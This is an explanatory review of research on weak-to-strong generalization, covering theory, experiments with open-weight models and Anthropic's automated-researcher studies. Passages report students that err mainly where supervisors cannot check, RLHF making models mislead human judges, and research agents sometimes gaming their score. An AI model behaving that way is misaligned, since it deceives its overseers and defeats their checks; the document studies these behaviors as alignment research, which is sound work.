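In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) paired a single student, Alibaba's Qwen-7B, with 28 different supervisors. The supervisors had roughly 60 to 774 million parameters and came from many families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Cerebras-GPT and Google's T5. The researchers largely reused OpenAI's released code and finetuned whole models on science questions, Amazon reviews and reading comprehension.

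They wanted to predict the student's error without any labels. Their theory starts from the idea that a student repeats a mistake on new questions only if its own internal representations can express that mistake. The harmful errors are then the ones that arise because the supervisor's representations are too poor for the task, and that the student's representations are rich enough to learn. The researchers estimate how much room there is for such errors with

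‖P_s (I − P_w)‖

Here P_w captures the patterns across the examples that the supervisor's representations can express, I − P_w the patterns they miss, and P_s the patterns that the student's representations can express. The double bars measure the largest overlap between what the supervisor misses and what the student can learn, and a smaller value should mean a better student.

To calculate P for a model, the researchers compare its activations on every pair of examples and break the resulting table of similarities into separate patterns. A pattern of strength λ gets the weight λ / (λ + β), where β is a setting. With β = 1, a pattern of strength 9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 gets about 0.09. In effect, a model can express only the patterns that are prominent in its activations.

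The measure ranked the supervisors well on all three tasks. Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings per task and reported the best, which inflates the result. But even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the student's error (1 would be a perfect ranking). Someone without labels could still use the measure, but would not know which settings to choose.

Among the smaller supervisors, size was a poor guide to how well the student would do. The researchers saw something similar with 150 small networks they had pretrained on molecules, where some smaller networks with more pretraining were better supervisors than larger ones with less. In a matched family, size and quality rise together, so OpenAI's series could not have separated the two this way.

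The measure predicts the student's error, though, not its gain over the supervisor. A supervisor with richer representations probably also produces more accurate labels, so better labels may explain part of the correlation. The theory might explain why OpenAI's students recovered more of the gap on some tasks than on others. Testing that would require the activations of OpenAI's models, so for now the theory is only known to be consistent with OpenAI's results.

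### Supervisors that make different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' answers instead of their activations to find out whether a student learns more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own.

Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The measure in the paper works the same way but also uses the probabilities that the models assign to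 each answer.

Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. They followed EleutherAI's setup, including the confidence loss. They measured the similarity between supervisor and student before the student had seen any weak labels, so they could test whether it predicted the student's improvement.

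Students did improve more when their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. But a student that starts far behind its supervisor will both disagree with it more and have more to gain. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35. That is still statistically significant, but similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, compared with 72% of the total variation before the correction.

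The average accuracies show how much the students had to gain:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training on weak labels | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Ceiling model and supervisor combined, counting a question if either is right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. The last row is higher than the ceiling because, on about 3% of all questions, the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong. Goel and colleagues argue that the true limit is therefore higher than OpenAI assumed, since a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's. To reach that limit, the student would have to choose correctly between its own answer and the supervisor's on each question.

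The weakly trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42.2% of those where the reverse was true. The first group was about 10% of all questions, so it contributed roughly 7 points to the student's accuracy, while the second contributed about 1. Elicitation therefore seems to matter much more than learning new things from the supervisor.

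Even that one point may be too generous. The researchers attribute all of the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but a second copy of the ceiling model, finetuned with a different seed, would probably also get some of these questions right. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the supervisor taught the student.

Burns and colleagues left open why gains vary so much between tasks, and similarity is a plausible part of the answer. OpenAI could have checked this in its own series, because the similarity between two models also varies from task to task. Outsiders can't check it, since OpenAI did not publish its models' individual answers. The correlation therefore doesn't yet explain OpenAI's data, and the researchers who reported it say they have not established cause and effect.

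They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If the mistakes of supervisors and students also become more similar, weak labels may help less in future. But they compared models of roughly equal ability, so the result is little direct evidence about a weak supervisor and a much stronger student.

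### The same student at different stages of pretraining

The larger models in OpenAI's series had more parameters and had also learned more in pretraining. Researchers can separate the two by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. These all have the same number of parameters and differ only in what the model has learned.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with public checkpoints, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were the 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which of two replies people or an AI model had preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers froze each student's pretrained parameters and trained only a new output layer, in a single pass over the weak labels.

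Early checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Later checkpoints improved steadily and overtook their supervisors, then accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. The clear failures for Pythia include roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start, so if the researchers used them in order, those 15 cover less than 3% of pretraining. Yao and colleagues call the change a "phase transition", although the improvement they describe is fairly gradual.

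This is the most direct evidence that the gain comes from what a student learned in pretraining. The design is stronger than a comparison across model sizes because the architecture and supervisor stay the same. The evidence supports the explanation Burns and colleagues gave for their own results, but the experiment used much smaller students and only preference data, and it did not finetune the whole model.

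The researchers also found that a checkpoint did better as a student if a linear probe could already predict the right answers from its activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the student was itself a linear layer on fixed activations, so the two numbers differ mainly in whether the layer was trained on correct or weak labels.

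The researchers make a similar point in theory, using a one-neuron model that has to find the right direction in d-dimensional space. A random starting direction has an alignment of only about 1/√d with the right one, or about 0.01 when d is 10,000. On sufficiently hard tasks, training from a random start on a number of examples proportional to d makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining has already brought the model close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels reduces its error until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The researchers acknowledge that other theoretical work has found gains without pretraining in special cases, so their claim that pretraining is essential applies to language models and not to every learner.

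### Written reasoning

OpenAI's students gave yes-or-no answers, chose chess moves or compared replies. Researchers have used open-weight pairs to extend the experiment to written solutions, as Shi and colleagues did in mathematics.

OpenAI could have run this experiment on its own matched family of models, so the difference is in the choice of task. The results extend the basic effect to generated reasoning, but they don't explain why it occurred on yes-or-no questions.

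### The disagreement bound

The link between disagreement and gain in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is a theorem about tasks where the answer is a number. It measures the error of each model as the average squared difference from the correct answers. Disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Under the theorem's conditions,

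student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

The proof treats the supervisor, the student and the correct answers as three points, with the squared distance between any two equal to their average squared difference. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the reachable region includes the correct answers and contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the other two points meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

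The theorem requires three conditions on the student and none on the supervisor. Each example in the table uses a single question whose correct answer is 1 and breaks one of these conditions.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The student is able to represent the correct answers | The supervisor answers 0.5, but the student can't go above 0. It answers 0, for a squared error of 1 against the supervisor's 0.25. |
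| The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so that the average of any two is also available | The supervisor answers 0.4, but the student can answer only 0 or 1. It picks 0, for an error of 1 against 0.36. |
| Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels | The supervisor answers 0.5 and the student could match it, but training stops at 0. The error is 1 against 0.25. |

In all three examples, the student disagrees with its supervisor and performs worse as a result. Disagreement helps only when it arises because the student cannot express the supervisor's mistakes. A second theorem relaxes the first and third conditions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student's representations improve and the number of weak labels grows.

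Training only a linear output layer on fixed representations satisfies the convexity condition. The theorem does not cover OpenAI's main results, because OpenAI finetuned all of its students' parameters and used mostly classification tasks. The theorem is consistent with OpenAI's finding that, on language tasks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors and scored higher, but it doesn't explain why those students disagreed.

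In experiments on artificial data, the student's gain almost exactly equaled its disagreement with the supervisor, but the match was weaker on real data. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports tests in which eight small networks supervised a larger one on predicting properties of molecules. On one data set, all eight students had errors above the predicted bound, which is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The best student's error was 1.07, and its bound was 0.90. On another data set, the bound was negative for several supervisors, although a squared error cannot be negative. The bound was still useful for choosing between students, since the lowest value identified the best student on two of the three data sets.

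### From numbers to yes-or-no answers

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the bound to classification, but only for an unusual training method.

Ordinary classification training minimizes a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the labels. Its value depends on the direction in which it is calculated. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the difference is 0.64 in the usual direction and 1.61 in reverse. The new bound requires the reverse direction. It also requires the student to average the predictions of many output layers, because the functions available to a single layer do not form a convex set.

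The researchers tested this with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor and the three larger versions as students, on four public language datasets that OpenAI had also used. They trained 100 output layers on each student and left the rest unchanged. Every student had a lower loss than the supervisor, and larger students disagreed with it more and had lower losses. Models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters therefore showed the same trend as OpenAI's series.

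However, the improvement was consistently smaller than the disagreement, although the bound requires it to be at least as large. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trace much of the discrepancy to the first condition in the table, because even with correct labels the students could not represent the right answers perfectly. When they scored the models against the best available student's answers instead of the true ones, the improvement matched the disagreement much more closely.

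This brings the theory closer to OpenAI's tasks but not to its training method. The bound also applies to loss, whereas OpenAI reported accuracy. So the bound, too, is consistent with OpenAI's results but does not predict them.

### Does the advantage survive more weak labels?

The disagreement bound holds even with unlimited weak labels. That seems to contradict both Burns and colleagues, who expected naive finetuning on unlimited data to lead the student to imitate its weak supervisor, and Busbridge and colleagues, who found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that enough data labeled by a weaker model eliminated the student's advantage.

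The apparent contradiction is explained by what the student can imitate. A student whose output layer alone is trained may never be able to reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes, however many examples it sees. But a large student may eventually reproduce them all if training can change every parameter. Its disagreement with the supervisor then falls to zero, and the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

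Busbridge and colleagues' finding could therefore help explain why OpenAI's students began to lose accuracy before finishing their first pass through the data. It came from different models and a different kind of training, so it supports that explanation but doesn't prove it.

A student can also copy its supervisor's errors during training without repeating them on new data. Xue and colleagues construct an example in which the supervisor receives the correct value mixed with noise and has an error of 0.40. The student's representations contain the correct value along with a lot of irrelevant random detail. The student uses this detail to memorize the noise in the supervisor's labels, and so fits them almost perfectly. But the detail is different for every new example, so the memorized noise has almost no effect on new data, where the student's error is 0.16.

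The disagreement bound holds exactly in this example. On new data, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student disagrees with it by 0.24, which leaves a student error of 0.16. This error remains because the student copies the supervisor's tendency to give answers that average only 60% of the correct value. The example shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even when it fits the weak labels completely, but OpenAI's students trained for one or two passes on most tasks and may not have fit theirs completely.

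The size of the gain may also depend on how well the supervisor was trained. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly error falls as data increases in a simple model that learns weights for a fixed set of random features. If the supervisor has the wrong size or settings, the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's. In some cases, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's never approaches zero.

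If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student can't improve on the supervisor's rate, although it might still have a somewhat lower error. This allows large gains, but it also suggests checking in any experiment with language models whether the gain shrinks when the supervisor is better tuned.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Most of this theory treats the student's representations as fixed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) instead analyzes a student whose representations change during training, as happened in OpenAI's full finetuning.

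Both models are small two-layer networks. The correct reward is a sum of components, one for each task, and each component depends on a single direction in input space. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each task's direction to a smaller region of that space, but has not identified the direction itself. The supervisor has specialized in one task, and its labels help the student find that task's direction.

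The number of examples the student needs depends on the size of the smaller region, not the whole space. If the region has s dimensions, the student needs on the order of s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 dimensions, that is about 1,000 examples. Without pretraining, a learner in a 10,000-dimensional space would need at least about 10,000. This makes precise the idea that weak labels only have to bring out what the student already partly learned in pretraining.

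Awano and Suzuki also prove that, under suitable conditions, the student keeps its features for other tasks, whereas ordinary finetuning on correct labels can destroy them. But the two methods differ in their inputs as well as their labels. The weak-to-strong student generates its own examples, nearly all relevant to the task, while ordinary finetuning draws examples from the whole input space. The advantage may therefore come from the choice of examples and not from the weak labels.

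OpenAI's students did not generate their own inputs, and OpenAI did not apply this method's mathematical transformation to the weak labels. The theorem also does not guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than its supervisor did. It explains how weak labels could elicit a feature efficiently, but not why GPT-4 outperformed the model that labeled its data.

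## Would a larger student have made the experiment a better test?

A larger student would not have removed either of the two main differences that Burns and colleagues see between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman AI. First, future models may copy human mistakes more easily than today's models copy a small model's mistakes. Second, the students in the experiment had probably already read human answers to many of the tasks. Both differences depend on what the student learned in pretraining and on who supervises it, so researchers can study them with fairly small models.

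### Would a larger student copy more mistakes?

A superhuman model trained on human labels might answer as a person would, even when it could give a more accurate answer. Alignment researchers call this failure the "human simulator".

In theory, a larger student could copy either less or more. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that train only a linear layer on fixed features. In the simplest case, with plenty of data,

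student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student has an error of 3 if it cannot represent the largest part of the supervisors' mistakes, and 6 if it can.

A larger student usually has a smaller first term, because its features describe the task better. But richer features can also represent more of the supervisor's mistakes, which increases the second term. A student that could represent everything would have a first term of zero and inherit every mistake, so it would do exactly as well as its supervisor. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly concludes that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training.

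A 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, gives a more intuitive version. Suppose 90% of the supervisor's answers are good and 10% are bad. A student that can represent a good or a bad source, but not this mixture of the two, will learn to copy the good one because it fits the data better. A strong enough student could represent the mixture and copy it. The post compares this to running an old video game on a modern computer, which has to be much more powerful than the original console.

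In OpenAI's experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less, up to GPT-4. A somewhat larger student would therefore probably have made copying the supervisor look like even less of a problem. The trend may reverse at some point, but nobody knows at what size.

Changing the student's pretraining data would be a more direct test. The forum post points out that GPT-4 could easily have learned to mimic its supervisor if it had read a lot of the supervisor's output in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain a small student on a lot of its supervisor's output and see whether it still outperforms the supervisor.

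### Tests with artificial mistakes

Burns and colleagues instead made the mistakes easier to copy. Their most extreme test, in which every prompt contained the weak label, removed almost all of the average gain. This test is harsher than the problem they expect, because a future model would have to predict its supervisor's answer rather than read it. A larger student would probably not have made this a better test, since even a small model can learn to repeat a word from its prompt.

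A more informative test used linear probes on SciQ, the set of science questions. The researchers took the activations of a medium-sized model and trained each supervisor on only some of the features in them. The student could use all the features, so it was able to reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000. The researchers then compared three kinds of mistakes:

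| Mistakes in the weak labels | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Those of a supervisor with fewer features | Barely improved on the supervisor, and copied many of its mistakes |
| Random, at the same rate | Scored well above the accuracy of the labels |
| Those of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random ones | Scored about as well as that supervisor without the random mistakes |

In the last case, the student filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones. The accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will gain from them.

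The language-task experiments with equally accurate artificial labels support the same conclusion, since PGR depended heavily on which questions were mislabeled. In some sets of labels, the mistakes were on questions where the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently correct. The researchers note that it is trivial to choose mistakes that give good results, such as random ones, but that human mistakes are what matter.

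People probably make more mistakes on hard questions, so the researchers also finetuned models on correct answers to easy questions only. In chess, models trained on very easy puzzles did well on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test. A more capable student may therefore help with this problem, at least on familiar kinds of questions.

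### Had the students already read the answers?

Burns and colleagues call the second difference "pretraining leakage". They think GPT-4's training data very probably contained science questions like those in SciQ. A superhuman model may have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, such as ones it learned through reinforcement learning. Those abilities could be harder to bring out with weak labels, in which case the results on language tasks are too optimistic.

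Chess may have had less leakage, because the games in the pretraining data contained the moves people played, which were not always the best. That could be why students of the weakest supervisors recovered so little of the gap there, but chess also differed from the language tasks in its answer format and training.

The image experiment with AlexNet was the team's direct test of leakage. AlexNet labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The students were linear layers on top of two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The researchers trained the students on 40,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000.

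Both students beat AlexNet. The student built on ViT-B/8 had a ceiling of 74.9%, and the one built on ResNet-50 had a ceiling of 63.7%. AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, so in that pairing the weak supervisor was the larger model. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) later used AlexNet to supervise a student built on DINOv2, DINO's successor.

The DINO experiment shows that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen labeled answers in pretraining, but it removes only part of the leakage. DINO learned from ImageNet's own photographs, which people had collected to illustrate the 1,000 categories, so the categories were already prominent in the data. The task is also one that people do well.

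A larger language model would probably have made leakage worse, because it would have trained on the same text as the smaller models in its family and memorized more of it. Researchers who want to avoid leakage need different tasks or different pretraining data, and can use small models for both.

### What happens with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. Burns and Leike later worked on a study at Anthropic that came fairly close to this, although its supervisors were adults. In that study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which the man had written. They were right on 60% of the test pairs. A Llama base model trained on correct labels reached about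 80%, so the people were weak supervisors on this task.

The researchers then put 48 human-labeled pairs into the model's prompt, but the model still fell short of its full ability. It reached 79.7% with labels it had generated itself. The method for generating them searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which each label is easy to predict from the others.

This is weak evidence that human mistakes hold a strong model back, because the human labels for those 48 pairs were only 53.8% accurate. With five labels per pair, that is about 129 correct out of 240, which is hard to tell apart from guessing. The model may have failed because the labels contained almost no information, rather than because it imitated human mistakes. The comparison also used prompting, while OpenAI's main experiments used finetuning.

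A second test used finetuning and much more data. The model had to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, and a majority vote of four people determined the correct answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.5% when trained on labels from single annotators and 68.0% when trained on its own labels. Wen and colleagues do not report how often a single annotator agreed with the majority, so it is unclear whether the student beat its human supervisors.

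When the researchers trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons, Anthropic's high-quality human labels gave better average results than self-generated labels for Claude 4 Sonnet, but slightly worse results for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Neither experiment shows whether small models are a good stand-in for people. To test that, researchers would need to train the same student on human labels and on equally accurate labels from a small model, then compare the results. The student would have to be better at the task than the people who labeled the data, but the blog experiment shows that an open-weight model can already meet that condition.

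The study also suggests a way around leakage, which is to have a weak supervisor try to teach a preference that the student could not have learned from its training data. The researchers invented such a preference, for poems that mention the sun. Without labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing.

### Students that fail where the supervisor cannot check

Average accuracy can also hide where a student makes its mistakes. A student might behave well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. *Super(ficial)-alignment* calls this "weak-to-strong deception" and tests for it with open-weight models.

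The supervisor taught the student to recognize harmless replies, and the researchers added a second, conflicting goal. In one version, they rewarded the student for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned toward it. In the other, they also trained it on examples of helpful replies. They then looked at the questions that the student answered correctly without the second goal but incorrectly with it.

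The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions the strong model can answer and the supervisor can't. A model counts as able to answer a question if, after training on correct labels, it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are on such questions, the score is 0.3.

With students of up to 6.7 billion parameters from the GPT-2 and OPT families, all reward modeling scores were around 0.2 or higher. Some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose as the gap in ability between supervisor and student widened. The researchers found the same pattern in a second training setup that included Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

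A positive score does not by itself show deception. If the student alone knew the answers to 30% of the test questions, new mistakes scattered at random would also give a score of 0.3. The researchers checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, which suggests that the new mistakes were increasingly concentrated on them.

The researchers suspect that the student detects what its supervisor does not know. A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are less confident or more often wrong on these questions, so the student learns the correct answers less firmly and a conflicting goal changes those answers first. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the scores. This result is also consistent with the simpler explanation, because such training gives the student little or no practice on questions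 that are difficult for its supervisor.

The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the word "deception", but the pattern would be a problem even without intent, because a supervisor could not see these mistakes. This is also the clearest case in which a more capable student improves the test, since the effect grows with the capability gap between student and supervisor, though the researchers could already see it with GPT-2.

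A student can also make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

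OpenAI's experiment could not have shown a student of any size influencing its supervisor's labels, because the supervisor labeled a fixed set of examples before the student began training. Burns and colleagues list a related test as future work: using reinforcement learning to train a model against a weakly supervised reward model and checking whether the reward model remains reliable.

### Was the gap already wide enough?

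Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is an imperfect analogy for supervising superhuman models. They say it removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and that future problem, which is that people in those experiments supervised models less capable than themselves. They call for better versions of the setup and for checks on how much the remaining differences matter. OpenAI's announcement says only that the setup captures "some key difficulties" of aligning superhuman models.

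This is a reasonable defense of the design, but it does not show how far the results would apply to human supervisors. A wider gap between the models would not show that either, and OpenAI's plans may not require one. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. As an example, they suggest that weak-to-strong methods might need to bridge at most four orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra compute. Their experiment already spanned seven orders of magnitude of ordinary training compute, and the open Cerebras-GPT family spans about four.

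## Do methods found on small open pairs work on frontier models?

The most direct test so far showed no clear benefit. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods on a pair of small public models. The best method almost closed the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise.

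### Why a frontier laboratory used small public models

Two of the study's five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper. At Anthropic they had access to models much stronger than GPT-4, but the team chose two open-weight models from Alibaba, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. The student was much better than the supervisor, so there was a gap to recover. The supervisor did better than chance, so its labels contained some information. Each finetuning run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The choice was also partly a matter of policy, since Anthropic's announcement says that all projects in its Fellows program, which supported part of the work, use open-weight models.

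The gap in training compute between the two models is about as large as in EleutherAI's pair. If Qwen3-4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly two orders of magnitude more than the estimate for Qwen1.5 0.5B.

Anthropic's study used a frontier model only to do the research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the training and analyzed the results. In OpenAI's study, people did this work, and GPT-4 was one of the models they trained. Anthropic's experiment is easier to repeat because anyone can pay to use Opus 4.6 as an agent, and Anthropic released the code, the datasets and its baseline methods.

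### Nine agents and one score

The agents worked on preferences between chat replies. Some test questions came from the same public collections as the training data, and the rest came from two other collections.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: naive finetuning, training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, having the strong model generate its own labels, and training it to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best PGR was 0.23.

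The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

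The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also sometimes gamed the score, so results on fresh test data are a better guide than the 0.97.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + evolution strategy | Finds a direction in the student's activations that seems to separate better from worse replies, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
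| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it with the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the patterns in the student's activations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's more confident labels first, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens labels that the student made little progress in learning | 0.62 |

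All of the methods except the MDL curriculum use the student's own predictions, activations or training progress to decide which weak labels to trust. EleutherAI had unsuccessfully tried simpler versions of this idea, such as discarding labels that a probe flagged as doubtful.

### How the EM posterior method works

EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to them. The method has five steps:

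1. Before any training, the student reads the two replies, A and B, and predicts which is better. It does this with several prompts and with the replies in both orders. Three prompts would give six predictions.
2. For each example, the method records how confident the supervisor was, the student's average prediction, how much its predictions varied, and whether they agreed with the weak label.
3. The method uses this information to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, with the student's opinion as a first guess at the truth.
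4. It combines the weak label with the student's opinion to get a new probability that A is better.
5. The student trains on these new labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the error rates again and recompute the labels. It does two rounds of this.

The fourth step uses Bayes's rule. Suppose the weak label is A, the student gives A a probability of p, and the supervisor picks the better reply with probability r on examples like this one. Then

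new probability of A = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p))

The table shows the result for two invented students, one confident that B is better and one nearly undecided.

| Supervisor's reliability (r) | Student gives A 20% | Student gives A 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 70% | 37% | 66% |
| 90% | 69% | 88% |

With the confident student, the method overturns the supervisor's label whenever the supervisor is less than 80% reliable, but with the undecided student the threshold is 55%. The method therefore corrects few labels unless the student is already fairly confident.

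The EM posterior method weights the student's predictions according to how reliable the supervisor seems, whereas OpenAI's confidence loss gives them the same weight on every example in a batch.

### New tasks, same models

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the methods discovered on chat preferences to mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings for the new data but not change the methods.

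The most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method reached about half that on coding. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on predictions the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

This is good evidence that at least one of the methods works beyond the chat data. But every test used the same supervisor model and the same student model, so the tests could not show whether the methods work on a larger student.

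### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

To find out, the team applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The data were pairs of chat replies compared for helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' "most effective method", which suggests it was the one that scored 0.94 on mathematics. The technical post describes it as only one of the top methods and identifies it as the EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. So the agents' best method has apparently never been tested at this scale.

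Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the first step of the method. Sonnet 4's base model showed only weak preferences when judging which reply was better, so the method could correct few labels, as with the undecided student in the table. It is unclear why a stronger model would show weaker preferences, but the replies in Anthropic's own data may have been closer in quality than those in the public datasets.

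The researchers suspect that the method may be sound and that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They asked the base model to answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to longer passages of text. But they also take the result as a sign that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they were developed on.

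The test with Sonnet 4 tried only one method, with one way of asking for the model's opinion, so the news site The Decoder's report that the results "vanished in production" is too strong. The test also changed the student, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show that size was the cause. The researchers give the gain in points instead of as a PGR, and even a very good method could not have gained many points if Sonnet 4 had little room to improve on this data.

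### Transfer can fail in either direction

Wen and colleagues warn that ideas discovered on small models may not work on large ones, and may do worse than ideas the agents would have found on large models directly. In their experiments, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models were not capable enough. These methods might work on a stronger model.

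A method may also fail on small models but work on strong ones if it relies on what a strong model can do without training. Similarly, OpenAI's confidence loss helped large students but slightly hurt small ones.

A lab that searches for methods on small models can test the best ones on a large model, and will find out if they fail there, as Anthropic did. But it won't discover that a method that did badly on the small models would have worked on the large one, because it has no reason to try that method again.

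### Methods that did work on larger models

A second Anthropic study had more success with larger models, though the increase in size was modest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

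For each kind of behavior, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger one. Their score was based on the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each benchmark:

share closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

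This measure resembles PGR, but it involves no weak supervisor and its ceiling is a perfect score. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior.

The researchers then repeated the training on larger models and tested them on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The improvement held for all ten behaviors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, lists the pairs of models:

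| Behavior | Model used in the search | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Sycophancy, prompt injection, reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
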